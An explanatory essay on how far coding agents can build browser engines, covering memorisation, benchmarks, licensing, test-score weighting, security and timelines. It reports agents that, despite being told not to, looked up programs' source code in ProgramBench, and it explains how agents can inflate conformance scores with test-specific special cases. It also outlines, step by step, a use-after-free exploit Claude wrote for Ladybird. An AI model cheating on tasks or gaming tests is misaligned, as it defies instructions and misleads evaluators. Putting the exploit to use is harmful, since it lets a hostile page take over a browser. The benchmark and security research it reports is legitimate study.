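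Telling agents not to cheat does not reliably stop them. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild 200 existing programs, normally without internet access. In one variation, they turned the internet on and told the models that cheating was still forbidden. Nine AI judges read each log, and a majority flagged cheating in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash. In most of the flagged runs, the agent had looked up the program's source code. The judges often disagreed, so the true rates are uncertain, but Yang and colleagues concluded that they had to block the internet completely.

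### Why a rule cannot remove memory

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model so that it predicts text better, and whatever the model learned from QuickJS's source is spread through those numbers. A developer who keeps QuickJS off the agent's machine still can't remove that from the model. Asking the model whether a line it wrote came from a document it had just read or from code in its training data doesn't give a reliable answer.

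Comparing the new code with the old doesn't settle the matter, because a model can remember what a piece of code does without remembering its wording. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They took openly available models for which they had two versions, one saved before and one after training on a particular set of code. They gave both versions the opening of a function from that set and had them write the rest. Claude Code then ran the original function and the two completions on about ten different inputs. The researchers counted the logic as memorised if three things were true:

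1. The later version's code behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
2. Its text was clearly different from the original's.
3. The earlier version's code did not behave like the original.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. The models reproduced another 0.3% to 1.0% nearly word for word. Text comparison alone missed over 90% of the functions that the researchers found by running the code.

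These rates don't apply directly to a browser project. The models were much smaller than the ones in coding agents, and the prompts included each function's name and some of the code before it. An agent starting from an empty folder has neither. On the other hand, the larger of two otherwise similar models memorised 20% to 70% more, and Meeus and colleagues found that models were more likely to memorise logic when the training data contained many variants of it. HTML parsing is an extreme case, since dozens of parsers implement the same algorithm from the same standard.

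Models may also remember the tests, because WPT, test262 and html5lib-tests have been public for years. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that models score higher on a benchmark when its questions were in their training data. Zhang and colleagues kept 90% of the HTML tests out of the agent's folder, but the model may have seen many of them in training. The 40 extra programs in Seconds_0's contest are safer evidence because they contained fresh random numbers.

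Still, a model that has seen many parsers can't simply write one from memory. Stenström's agents needed a long series of repairs to produce theirs. On SWE-AGI's HTML task, Opus 4.5 stopped after passing little more than half the tests, while Opus 4.6, which had presumably seen the same parsers, passed them all.

### MirrorCode: rebuilding a program without its source

Epoch AI and METR built their benchmark MirrorCode so that agents couldn't look up existing code, then tried to find out how much the models remembered. The benchmark has 25 target programs, from small Unix utilities to programming language interpreters, all of which run from a command line and print text.

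An agent gets the program's documentation, some of its tests, and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It can use that copy to settle whatever the documentation leaves open. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who led the work, says on Epoch AI's podcast that the agent can try any input as often as it likes and see the exact output. The agent has no internet access. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test, including the ones hidden from the agent, which average 34% of the total.

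Epoch AI also tried to block common ways of cheating. It scores the finished code on a separate machine that doesn't have the original program, so the agent's version can't call it. It uses hidden tests so that a program can't pass by storing the expected answers. When the developers told agents to cheat if they could, none succeeded.

By that strict rule, even Opus 4.7's rebuild of the 16,000-line gotree, which took 14 hours and cost $251, doesn't count as solved, because it failed a single test of a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI's estimate of 2 to 17 weeks for a human engineer is uncertain. Adamczewski says the benchmark's human times are guesses, and calls his own guess for another task extremely speculative.

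That other task is the closest to a web standard. CommonMark is a precise specification of Markdown, the simple notation that many websites use for formatted text, and it defines how Markdown turns into HTML. The reference program has about 16,000 lines of C, and agents could already rebuild it before the benchmark came out. But CommonMark has public implementations in many languages, so this is one of the tasks where memory could help most.

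Opus 4.7 had the best score, 56%, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the results in June. GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models handled the small programs reliably, and none solved a large one. Failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. These models are older than the ones that wrote SWB. Epoch AI estimates that the best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

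The run in the headline worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human involvement and cost $2,600. No model solved a large program, so this run must also have fallen short of a perfect score. One of the hardest targets was Pkl, a configuration language that Apple released in 2024, which has 61,000 lines according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. Before the launch, Adamczewski's best guess was that agents with a bigger token budget could rebuild anything up to about 100,000 lines, but that had not happened by June.

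The scores on Epoch AI's leaderboard are not comparable with those in the MirrorCode paper. The leaderboard drops the small programs and covers the other 15, each in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Agents get three attempts of up to seven days and 10 billion tokens each, whereas the paper allowed one billion tokens for all but the largest programs. Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 programs private, which makes it harder for future models to train on the tasks.

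### What the memorisation screen found

All the targets are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen their code. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization and compared these with the agents' results. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did.

If agents relied mainly on memory, the programs they remembered should have been the easiest to build. Their failures on remembered programs are weaker evidence against this than their successes on programs that passed the screen, because famous programs tend to be both well remembered and large, and a model could remember much of an interpreter without being able to finish it. But the successes are convincing only if the screen is reliable, and a screen for remembered text would miss the restructured logic that Meeus and colleagues found. Epoch AI says it can't rule out that memory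 contributes, though it expects agents to do about as well on code that no model has seen.

Another objection, from a reader who commented on the June newsletter, is that most of the targets are collections of standard functions with little architecture, and the training data contains countless examples of each function. Even a model that had never seen gotree would have seen plenty of code for reading and rearranging trees. Screening for individual programs cannot remove this kind of memory, which also helps with browsers because they are full of tokenizers, trees and caches. Human engineers rely on the same sort of knowledge, so it seems fair to count it as skill rather than copying.

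MirrorCode points out that an agent without the source has to devise a structure for the whole program. ProgramBench has some evidence that agents do this. Among the solutions that passed at least three quarters of the tests, the median solution had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Half of all attempts were in a different programming language from the original. The models may have remembered something about the originals, but they were not reciting the code.

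### Documents without tests

An experimenter could separate reading from memory by giving an agent the same job four times: with the specification alone, with the tests alone, with both, and with neither. The run with neither would measure what the model already knew. None of these projects did this, but some come close to one of the four cases.

Cursor's SQLite experiment came closest to giving agents a specification without tests. The agents worked from the manual without knowing about the tests, and the newer system still got a perfect score. This is the best sign that agents can turn a very long document into a working program. But SQLite is one of the most widely copied programs, and its source is in the public domain, so a model could have taken some details from the manual and much of the design from memory.

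In ProgramBench the agents also had no visible tests, though they had the documentation and a copy of the program that they could run but not read. The results were far worse.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench | SWE-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 | 22 |
| Document | The program's documentation | The program's documentation | Standards and similar documents |
| Original program to run | Yes | Yes | No |
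| Visible tests | About two thirds | None | 10% |
| Language | Set by the task | The agent's choice | MoonBit |
| Internet | No | No | Yes |
| Best model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Tasks fully solved | 56% | 0% | 86% (19 of 22) |

Opus 4.7 had the best result on both of the first two benchmarks, so the gap between its results comes mostly from the conditions. On ProgramBench it passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs, and it spent an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 on gotree. Across all nine models, the agent handed in its work voluntarily in 98% of the runs, so the limits of six hours and 1,000 steps do not explain the low score. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in a single step and changed little afterwards.

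Without a list of failing tests, the agents seem to have had no clear sign that their work was unfinished. They could have kept comparing their program with the original, as Claude does with SWB and Chromium, but they had to think of the comparisons themselves. If this explanation is right, visible tests mainly keep an agent working, and it learns what to do from the documents. The two benchmarks also differ in their harnesses and test suites, so this is only the most likely explanation.

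### Tests without documents

Ladybird's undo and redo had no specification to follow, only recordings of what other browsers do. SWB is a similar case, since Rašić reports only a list of sites and Chromium's behaviour as inputs. Lawson's agent had both a specification and tests, but it may have made little use of the specification.

Agents can therefore build much of an engine without reading the specifications, as long as they have correct results to compare against. The engine will be right in the cases somebody checked. For the cases in between, the agent has to guess the general rule from examples, and the model's memory of existing engines probably makes many of those guesses good.

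Session logs could show which documents an agent opened before it wrote each piece of code, but they would be hard to interpret because one command can load an entire standard. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex used only a handful of actions on the URL task's documents. It could have read everything it needed in those few actions, or it could have already known the URL standard.

### An unusual programming language

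SWE-AGI uses the MoonBit language as a precaution against memorised code. Zhang and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 still solved 15 of the 22 tasks, Opus 4.5 solved 10, and both Codex models did better. Agents can therefore write long programs in a language they have barely seen.

Changing the language does little to stop agents from working from memory, though, because they are best at translation. A model that has learned how html5ever works in Rust could write the same logic in MoonBit, much as other agents ported JustHTML to JavaScript, Swift and OCaml.

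Yang and colleagues tested whether agents rely on remembered code by forcing them to use a different language from the original program's. If they did, all the models should have done worse. The two Opus models did, but the three GPT models improved by 4.2% each, and the others hardly changed. The share of runs in Python also rose from 36% to 51%. The GPT models may have done better because they were using a language that suited them, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

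### New rules and altered rules

Agents have less to remember about a standard that few engines have implemented. The best example so far is Temporal, the date and time library that accounted for most of Node's failures in Matos's comparison. Even if all the failures of Fable 5's engine in Seconds_0's contest were in Temporal, the engine would have passed 77% of the Temporal cases, and it probably passed many more.

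However, Temporal was not completely new to the models. Developers had been testing it in public for years before it entered the standard, and Firefox has included it since 2025. Fable 5 also had ECMA-262 and every Temporal test on its machine. Fable 5's result shows that agents can handle a large and fairly recent addition, but not how much they needed the specification.

A rule that has changed is more useful than one that is merely new, because memory and the document then give different answers. The HTML Standard contains one. Until recently, a parser had to throw away most tags inside a `<select>` menu, such as the `b` in this one:

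```html
<select><option><b>One</b></option></select>
```

WHATWG changed the HTML parsing rules so that `<select>` menus can contain formatted text, and removed two of the parser's insertion modes. Almost every older parser drops a `<b>` tag inside a `<select>`, while a parser that follows the current text keeps it. To test whether an agent works from the specification or from memory, somebody could give it the current chapter without any tests and check whether its parser keeps the `<b>` in the tree. The trial would work only with models trained mostly on code from before the change, and it would cost a few dollars.

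Deliberately altering the specification would test this with any model. An experimenter could edit the HTML Standard so that `</b>` also cancels any formatting that began after the `b`. The 4 on the sample page would then come out plain instead of italic. No existing parser does this, so an agent that produced a plain 4 must have got the rule from the edited text. With 50 such edits spread across the chapter's 40,000 words, the share that the agent followed would measure how thoroughly it reads a long document. None of the projects in the table above tried this, though it would answer the question most directly.

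### Licences and clean rooms

Copyright protects the way a program is written but not what the program does. To imitate a program safely, companies have long used a "clean room". One group studies the original and writes down what it does, and a second group, which has never seen the original's code, writes a new program from that description. Web standards already provide the description, but coding agents may not qualify as the second group, because current coding models can't be assumed never to have seen a browser's code.

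Carlini nevertheless called his C compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access while writing it. For people, the term has traditionally meant that they had never seen the original source. Claude couldn't open GCC's source during the project, but it may have seen it before.

This distinction was central to a dispute in early 2026 over chardet, a Python library that guesses the character encoding of a text. Browsers also have to guess when a page doesn't declare its encoding, and chardet began as a port of Mozilla's code, according to Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy*. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires published modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard, its main maintainer since 2013, wanted a more permissive licence so that Python's standard library could include it. He had Claude rewrite chardet and published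 the result as version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence.

In a complaint that Willison reprints, Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to do this. He argued that their claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant because they had had ample exposure to the old code. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard defends the rewrite with transcripts of every time Claude touched the old code. He also discusses Claude's prior knowledge of chardet. The new version is 41 times faster and has about 22 files instead of 100. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* reports that a code plagiarism checker found an average similarity of 0.04% between the two versions. In ShiftMag's view, Blanchard's mistake was publishing the rewrite under chardet's name rather than as a separate project.

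Richard Fontana, one of the LGPL's drafters, saw no basis so far for requiring version 7.0.0 to stay under the licence. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected material from the old versions in the new one. Pilgrim's objection was that the rewriters had seen the old code. A clean room is a way to prove that nobody copied, but working without one isn't proof of copying. Fontana's comment was informal and no court has to follow it, but his test is more practical for AI-written code because Pilgrim's would rule out any model trained on the original.

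Applying Fontana's test takes more than a similarity score. The checker's finding of 0.04% similarity is good evidence that Claude didn't reproduce chardet's text, but Meeus and colleagues showed that a model can reproduce a function's logic in code that looks quite different. Whether that is infringement depends on how much of the logic the original programmer invented and how much any program for the same job would need.

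If a model reproduced code from an existing browser engine, the consequences would depend on which code it was. Most of Chromium's own code has a permissive licence that mainly requires copies to keep the copyright notice. Firefox's engine is under the Mozilla Public License, which requires anyone who distributes changed versions of its files to publish their source. Large parts of WebKit are under the LGPL. An open-source project like SWB could probably fix a problem by adding a notice or replacing a file. A company selling a closed browser would face a greater risk, and would need to keep its agents' logs and compare their code with the main engines before release.

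Even that comparison could overstate or understate copying. An agent that followed the numbered steps in ECMA-262 or the HTML Standard as closely as Ladybird's developers do would write functions that look much like Ladybird's without copying them. In CSS layout, where the older specifications leave the method to the implementer, a close resemblance to one engine would be much stronger evidence of copying.

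## What does a high test score leave out?

Ladybird's WPT score was already close to Chrome's when Kling warned that its alpha would fail on some websites and sometimes crash. A browser can score well and still have these problems because WPT gives some features far more weight than others and barely measures how well a browser handles real sites, how fast or safe it is, or whether anyone can keep it up to date.

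### Half the subtests in 2% of the files

Nobody balances the number of WPT tests across web features. WPT exists to help engineers find bugs, so its maintainers want tests to be easy to add. Text encoding tests are the easiest to add in bulk because a program can write one subtest for every character in a conversion table, and the old Chinese, Japanese and Korean tables have thousands of characters each.

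In a 2018 run logged in Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 11292*, the encoding tests had 960,177 subtests in 1,078 files, or about 890 per file. In *Brian Specific Failures*, Kardell later counted 1,866,346 subtests in 55,176 files for all of WPT. If the encoding tests had not changed much in between, they made up about 2% of the files and just over half of the subtests, while the other files averaged about 17 subtests each. Ladybird's figure for the encoding tests' share of subtests in 2024 was higher, at over 60%.

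Two engines can therefore have the same total and be very different to use. Here are two invented engines, scored on a suite of roughly that size:

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding subtests passed (of 960,000) | 960,000 (100%) | 384,000 (40%) |
| All other subtests passed (of 906,000) | 302,000 (33%) | 878,000 (97%) |
| Total | 1,262,000 (68%) | 1,262,000 (68%) |

Engine B would show most websites correctly, because nearly all of them now use one encoding, UTF-8. Engine A would decode a Japanese page from 1998 correctly but get much of its layout wrong.

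Servo and Ladybird once showed a milder version of this. The Libre News' *Servo vs Ladybird* compared them before Ladybird had a JIT compiler. Ladybird passed 88% of all WPT subtests and Servo 76%, but Servo passed more of the CSS tests, 49% to Ladybird's 42%, because its developers had concentrated on layout.

The unit of counting can also change which browser comes last. Kardell counted the tests that only one of Chrome, Firefox and Safari failed. Safari had the most by file, 4,263 to Firefox's 2,290, but Firefox had the most by subtest, 16,791 to Safari's 14,867. He also found 2,724 files that fail in every major browser. Only 348 of those are labelled as testing features that browser makers have not yet agreed on, and he could not explain the rest. A new engine that passed these 2,724 files would raise its score with behaviour no website can rely on.

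### Interop and Apple's 90%

Interop is a yearly project in which the main browser makers choose a list of features and agree on the tests for each. It averages the scores of the test files, as Servo does for one of its two pass rates, so a file with a thousand subtests counts the same as a file with one. The result can differ widely from the share of subtests passed. In one example, a browser passed 225 of the 258 subtests in 109 files, or 87%, but scored 96% by Interop's method.

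Interop's choice of features makes it a better guide to what web developers need, but it suits engines that already work as general browsers. If tables are not on that year's list, an engine that gets basic tables wrong could fail on most of the web without losing any points.

Apple uses the raw count. Browsers on iPhones and iPads had to use Apple's WebKit until the European Union's competition rules forced a change. Apple's *Using alternative browser engines in the European Union* requires any other engine to pass 80% of test262 and 90% of WPT, measured against the highest number of subtests that any browser on the public results site runs. The engine must also reach these thresholds with its JIT compiler off, because users can switch JIT compilation off in Lockdown Mode, a high-security setting. *Using alternative browser engines in Japan* sets the same thresholds.

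By Kardell's count of the suite, an engine that passed every encoding test would need to pass only 79% of the rest to reach 90% overall. New tests can also raise a score. Ladybird crossed 90% in the month of WPT's large WebAssembly update (Ladybird, 2025). If it passed all the added subtests and finished the month just above 90%, it would have scored about 89.5% without them.

Agents can now exceed the JavaScript threshold in a day. Several engines in Seconds_0's contest passed well over 80% of their cases, though the contest's selection of tests left out some folders. But the tests are the smallest part of Apple's conditions. Apple requires memory-safe languages, or added protections in other languages, for all code that handles web content. It also requires separate processes to limit the damage from an attack, and fixes for most reported vulnerabilities within 30 days. Open Web Advocacy's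 *Apple's Browser Engine Ban Persists, Even Under the DMA* argues that Apple's contract terms are a barrier as well. The group, which campaigns against Apple's restrictions, also complains that Apple has not promised to keep updating these browsers when a European user spends more than 30 days abroad.

### Sites that turn a browser away

One missing function can disable a whole site. TradingView, which draws financial charts, checks for certain browser features before it starts. Until May 2026 Ladybird lacked one of them, a function that lists a page's background scripts, so the charts did not appear. Ladybird's developers fixed that, along with a drawing fault that made translucent parts of the chart grow darker as the mouse moved. In the same month they fixed a browser crash that happened when a user moved around within a page on Shopify.

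Other fixes concern behaviour that standards mostly leave to browsers. People selecting messages in Discord, a chat service, often start dragging from the margin or beside someone's picture. This had no effect in Ladybird, so the team made selection more forgiving. The HTML Standard also allows a browser to guess the encoding of a page that doesn't declare one, but doesn't define how, and the team adopted an existing detector.

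An agent can work on these faults in its usual loop by loading the site in Chrome and comparing. Bot checks are harder because their tests may be secret. Cloudflare's Turnstile, which many websites use, runs undisclosed tests to decide whether a visitor is using a real browser. It rejected Ladybird until May 2026. The Ladybird team had spent months closing small gaps that Turnstile seemed to test for, and Cloudflare also changed something, so the team can't tell which combination of changes worked.

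An engine's developers may get no useful error from such a check. homhamilton, in *cloudflare turnstile wont load and javascript console is unhelpful*, reported that SeaMonkey, a small browser related to Firefox, showed only an empty white box. Turnstile locked people out of sites including the W3C's own page validator. On another small browser, based on WebKit, Turnstile's test page gave an error that the graphics hardware information was "spoofed". According to hacktivis.me, WebKit has withheld that information for years to protect users from tracking.

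Cloudflare's *Supported browsers*, updated in August 2026, still lists custom or heavily modified engines among browsers with "limited support". The page excludes automated browsers, which include Cloudflare's own Kitesurf.

Some sites block a browser or show a warning based on its name alone. Vivaldi is built on Chromium, so it handles pages almost exactly as Chrome does. When it identified itself as Vivaldi, WhatsApp's web version blocked it and Google Docs displayed a warning. Vivaldi now identifies itself as Chrome.

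An engine could follow the W3C standard for copy-protected video perfectly and still not play a film on Netflix or a similar service. The standard lets a page request decryption, but a separate closed program, usually Google's Widevine, does the decrypting. A browser needs a contract to include that program, and the program's owner decides which browsers may have it. Ordinary streaming doesn't need this permission. Ladybird users have had YouTube quality settings up to 4K since the browser turned on the standard way of feeding video to the player in pieces.

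Coding agents can't speed up negotiations with Google over Widevine or make Cloudflare recognise a browser. These steps could easily become the slowest part of bringing a new engine to the public, though a browser with few users can do without Widevine for some time.

### What makes an engine fast

WPT and test262 scores don't measure speed, because a test passes as long as it finishes within the time limit. When The Libre News compared Ladybird and Servo, Ladybird was well ahead on WPT as a whole, but Servo scored about seven times as high on Speedometer 2, which Ladybird took about twenty minutes to finish. On Octane, an older benchmark that is almost pure JavaScript, Servo scored more than ten times as high.

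Much of this gap came from the JIT compiler in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which Servo uses. Ladybird then had only an interpreter. Similarly, V8 lost 94% of its score in the old QuickJS table when its JIT compiler was off. The agents in Seconds_0's speed rounds made an interpreter up to five times as fast, which is well short of the speedup V8 gets from its JIT compiler.

Ladybird published before-and-after figures for October 2026, the month it introduced its own JIT compiler. Its Octane score rose 4.7-fold, with a jump when the team turned the compiler on. Speedometer 3 rose much less, from 5.9 to 8.6, or 1.46 times. A web application spends much of its time in the DOM, styling and layout, and faster scripts don't shorten those. Suppose scripts ran 4.7 times as fast and nothing else changed. To get a total gain of 1.46, scripts must have taken about 40% of the original time:

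1 / (0.6 + 0.4 / 4.7) ≈ 1.46

Other changes were also made that month, so the true share could be lower. Without faster layout and styling, a JIT compiler could at most have roughly doubled this score.

Layout can also repeat work unnecessarily. The `div` on the sample page shrinks to fit its contents, so the engine lays out the paragraph once to measure the digits and again at the final width. If ten such boxes were nested, a simple engine would lay out the contents twice for each layout of a box, processing the innermost contents 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. Storing each box's measured width reduces this to about two passes per box. The result on screen is identical, so no conformance test would show the difference. In May, Ladybird removed repeated work of this kind when laying out long Hacker News threads, which are full of nested tables.

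In May, Ladybird moved scrolling into a separate process so that it stays smooth while the main thread is busy. In October, it extended parallel rendering to style and layout. This doesn't make a long script finish sooner, but it keeps the page responsive while the script runs. A page can lose most of this benefit if its scripts repeatedly ask for elements' widths, because each request still has to wait for layout.

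Memory also matters to people with many tabs open. Ladybird now keeps translated scripts on disk, which saves hundreds of megabytes of memory on large websites. After Willison opened seven tabs in the alpha, one was using 819 megabytes.

### Hours for Ladybird, months for Chrome

In April 2026 the security researchers Dang and Duong (2026), in *RCE in Ladybird*, described how easily a hostile web page could take over a young engine. Dang gave Claude the source code, and within a few hours it had found a flaw and written a web page that started a program on the visitor's computer. The flaw works like this:

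1. A page creates a block of memory that its scripts and WebAssembly code share, and a typed array, a list of numbers that reads and writes the block. For speed, the engine stores the block's address inside the array.
2. The script makes the memory bigger. The engine frees the old block and updates the address in the array.
3. The script makes the memory bigger again. The engine has lost track of the array by now and leaves the old address in it.
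4. The array reads and writes memory that the engine has freed and may have given to other objects. By altering those objects, the script can take over the process.

The update in step 2 was itself a security fix. A researcher called tsune had reported the bug a few days earlier, and Ladybird had merged a repair. A test that grew the memory once would have passed after that repair, but Claude's attack worked by growing it twice.

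As far as Dang and Duong knew when they started, there was no published attack on Ladybird for Claude to learn from. They think Claude didn't need one, because every fast JavaScript engine ends up with similar internal structures and the methods for attacking V8 and Safari's engine carry over. If so, being new gives an engine written by agents little protection, and other agents could attack it on the day of its release.

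Safari would have stopped the same attack at three points. It limits the memory that typed arrays can reach, which would have kept the script from anything useful. Apple's processors end a process that jumps to an address without a valid signature. The sandbox, which restricts what a process may do, would have kept the page from starting another program. Chrome has equivalent defences. Dang and Duong estimate that breaking into one of Chrome's page processes takes a specialist team months and still leaves the attackers inside the sandbox. They attribute the difference to eighteen years of work, with each layer added in response to earlier attacks.

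Ladybird has since added sandboxes for its helper programs and worked on its "exploit cage". It already ran each of Willison's seven tabs in its own process, which keeps a hostile page away from the data in other tabs as long as the sandbox around each process holds. Kling makes no promises about the alpha's security, so Willison decided to use it for anonymous browsing but not to sign in to GitHub or Gmail.

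As far as anyone knows, people wrote most of the code that attack passed through. The same is true of a second serious WebAssembly flaw, which VulnCheck rated 8.9 out of 10. In that one, the engine kept a reference to a temporary value that no longer existed. Such bugs come partly from the need for speed. When todsacerdoti posted *Pwning the Ladybird Browser*, a 2025 write-up of an earlier attack, Kling replied that the JavaScript engine was slightly less defensive than the rest of the code because it had to be fast.

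Nobody has published a security audit of a browser that agents wrote. The nearest measurement is the memory checks in Seconds_0's contest, which exposed over a hundred times as many failures in GPT-5.5's engine as in Fable 5's. Even Fable 5's result doesn't guarantee that its engine is secure, because test262 contains legitimate scripts rather than the malicious ones an attacker would write.

The agents behind FastRender, one-agent-one-browser and SWB all used Rust, whose compiler normally rejects code that keeps an address after the memory has been freed. But it cannot check the machine code that a JIT compiler generates while a page runs. If the JIT compiler wrongly concludes that a value is always an integer, the generated code may treat the next value's address as a number, or a number as an address. Anthropic describes Claude exploiting a fault of this general kind in Firefox's JIT compilation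 of WebAssembly. SWB avoids this danger because it has no JIT compiler, but that also makes it slower.

Claude had much more trouble exploiting Firefox than Ladybird. It produced a working exploit in 2 of about 350 attempts, and only with the sandbox removed. Finding flaws was easier for Claude, which found 22 in a two-week audit of Firefox. Defenders can run the same audit before each release. They could also have an agent attack every security fix, which might have caught the incomplete fix in Ladybird. A small team would struggle most with the pace, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the team's own agents missed, and the team has to ship a repair to every user before the attacker uses it.

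### Keeping an engine alive

Most of the daily changes to web-platform-tests (WPT) are tiny. In early December 2026, for example, contributors adjusted tests for inserting streamed markup into a page, digital wallets, image masks and the `<meter>` element. But some changes reflect a new rule that every engine has to adopt, such as the new treatment of `<select>` menus. An engine that nobody updates falls further behind the tests every week.

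Some of the code is also short-lived, but a passing test counts the same in WPT however long the code behind it lasts. In May, Ladybird added a JIT compiler for WebAssembly built on Cranelift, an existing code generator, which made one benchmark run about eight times as fast. In October the team replaced both the compiler and the old interpreter with a new engine that also supports newer parts of the language. In 2025 Ladybird had added XPath, a way of searching a page's tree, by copying the page into the format of an outside library. The developers called this a short-term solution because the library's rules differ from the DOM's in ways they could not work around.

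METR has found that project maintainers would reject many agent-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark made of real bug reports from open-source projects. An agent can also raise its score on a conformance suite with code that is hard to maintain. For example, it can fix a failing layout test by adding a special case for that test's situation, which leaves the next person to change the layout code with one more exception to work around. After a few thousand such fixes, maintainers may not know which exceptions matter.

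The earlier experiments show signs of this. FastRender got a low rating for maintainability, Terzian criticized its rendering loop, and regressions stalled Carlini's C compiler. These results come from models of early 2026 or before, working with little supervision. SWB is newer and was built one feature at a time, but it has not had an outside review.

Agents may be able to do the maintenance as well. A long file full of exceptions is less of an obstacle to an agent than to a person, and if a component becomes unmanageable, rewriting it now takes much less work than it used to. Ladybird's agents gained most of October's new passes in a seven-year-old codebase they had not designed. Fable 5 fixed most of the remaining failures in its JavaScript engine without leaving any regressions, and Matos's agent made jsse much faster after its perfect score. If a maintainer would reject a change only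 because it is hard for people to read, that objection matters less when people no longer read the code.

That last argument is weaker for browsers than for most software. Somebody has to decide whether a security fix is complete, and a person who can't follow the code has to rely on an agent's judgment. Ladybird's evidence also comes from a project whose engineers chose the architecture and judged the changes. Most of the repair runs in Seconds_0's contest did break something that had worked, and they lasted only about six hours.

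The bigger problem is that the evidence covers so little time. FastRender, the oldest of the three main agent-built browsers, became public in January 2026, and SWB is about two months old. A useful trial would leave SWB or jsse to its agents for a year, have them follow every change to the standards, and record the pass rate, the regressions and the tokens spent on each repair. If the tokens needed per repair kept rising, the code would be getting worse faster than the agents could fix it.

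## How fast could agents do it?

Starting from scratch, agents took three days to build a browser that shows simple pages and ten hours to build a nearly complete JavaScript interpreter. Nobody has measured how long they take to build an engine that passes most of the Web Platform Tests (WPT), or one that the public could safely use. With the models of late 2026, agents would probably need two to six months to build an engine that passes 90% of WPT, and one and a half to three and a half years to build one fit for public use.

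| Meaning of "done" | Fastest agent result | Human counterpart | Ratio of calendar times | Estimate for a new engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs sample pages | 3 days (one-agent-one-browser) | 6 months (Netscape's beta) | About 60 | 1 to 3 days |
| Passes most of test262 | 10 hours (Fable 5, 97.7%) | About 2 years (QuickJS) | About 1,750 | 1 day |
| Passes 90% of WPT | None | 6 years 4 months (Ladybird) | None | 2 to 6 months |
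| Works on sites people visit | 7 weeks (SWB, for a chosen list) | 3 years 3 months (Ladybird in September 2022) | About 24 | 2 months for a chosen list, 6 to 18 months for the web at large |
| Fast and safe enough for the public | None | 29 months (Chrome's beta, with WebKit); 9 years planned (Ladybird) | None | 1½ to 3½ years |

### What the ratios compare

Netscape's browser and the one-agent browser have little in common. Netscape's programmers were making a commercial product and didn't have to support CSS. The agent's browser handles a good deal of CSS but can't submit a form, and Willison (2026) notes that it leaves image and text rendering to the operating system. The ratio in person-days is closer to 360 than 60, because six people worked on Netscape's browser and one person directed the agent.

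The JavaScript ratio is the largest and probably the most inflated. QuickJS's two developers may have worked on it only part of the time. If they put in one working year between them, about 2,000 hours, the ratio falls from 1,750 to 200. They also built an engine that other programs could embed, while Fable 5 only had to pass tests that it could run any number of times.

No agent-built engine has a published score on all of WPT, so the estimate in the table rests on two rough calculations. In October, Ladybird's agents added about 60,000 passing subtests in five days, while people had taken about five months to add that many in 2025. At the agents' rate of 12,000 a day, it would take 168 days to pass about 2.02 million subtests, which is 90% of the number Chrome passes. Building an engine could take longer than this, because Ladybird's agents already had a working engine to improve, or less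 time, because people had already fixed the large clusters of failures and left the agents with the small ones. The two-month figure comes from the worked example further on, which uses assumed inputs.

SWB took seven weeks. Ladybird took 39 months, about 24 times as long, to reach the point where Kling used it for most of his browser development, and even then far more websites failed than worked. SWB may well be better than Ladybird was at that point, in which case 24 is too low. But the comparison is also unfair to Ladybird, because Kling did not work on it full time until 2021 and Claude could ignore any feature that Rašić's sites didn't use.

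Ladybird's past year is the best guide to how long agents would need to get an engine working on the web at large. Ladybird passed 90% of WPT in October 2025 and released its alpha 13 months later, when most of the sites that Willison tried worked. Agents would have a similar list of broken sites to fix after their engine passed the tests. Allowing four months to a year for those fixes gives a total of six to 18 months, including the time to pass the tests.

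Ladybird's developers planned their stable version for 2028, a year or two after the alpha. Adding that year or two gives an estimate of one and a half to three and a half years for a public browser. Agents could write sandboxes and a JIT compiler in much less time. But outsiders need time to attack a browser and report what they find, and its developers can't rush the process of passing Cloudflare's bot checks or getting a contract for Widevine.

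### Typing speed and test time

Writing the final code takes little of an agent's time. A line of code is roughly ten tokens, so a model producing 100 tokens a second continuously could write SWB's 400,000 lines in 11 hours. Fable 5 produced 4.9 million output tokens for a JavaScript engine of 30,043 lines, or about 160 tokens for each line it kept. Most of those tokens went into reasoning, commands, notes and code that it later replaced.

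Agents also spend much of their time reading, compiling, running tests or waiting. Carlini's 16 agents produced 140 million output tokens in two weeks, or about seven tokens a second each if all of them ran throughout. Models can write many times faster than that, so these agents spent most of their time not writing. A model with twice the output speed would have shortened the project only a little.

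Test time depends on the engine as well as the suite. QuickJS runs test262 in about two minutes on one processor core, while jsse needed 15 to 20 minutes on 128 cores. In Seconds_0's repair contest, the full check took an hour. An agent that makes its engine faster early speeds up every later step of its work. The tests don't depend on one another, so a team that can afford more machines can also split the suite across them.

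### How far more agents help

Adding agents speeds up only the work they can do in parallel. Suppose a new engine takes 50,000 changes of half an hour each, and 5% of them have to happen in order because each builds on the one before. An agent can't write table layout before the engine has boxes, or test a click handler before scripts can reach the DOM. These numbers are assumptions, though FastRender's nearly 30,000 commits suggest that 50,000 changes is about the right size.

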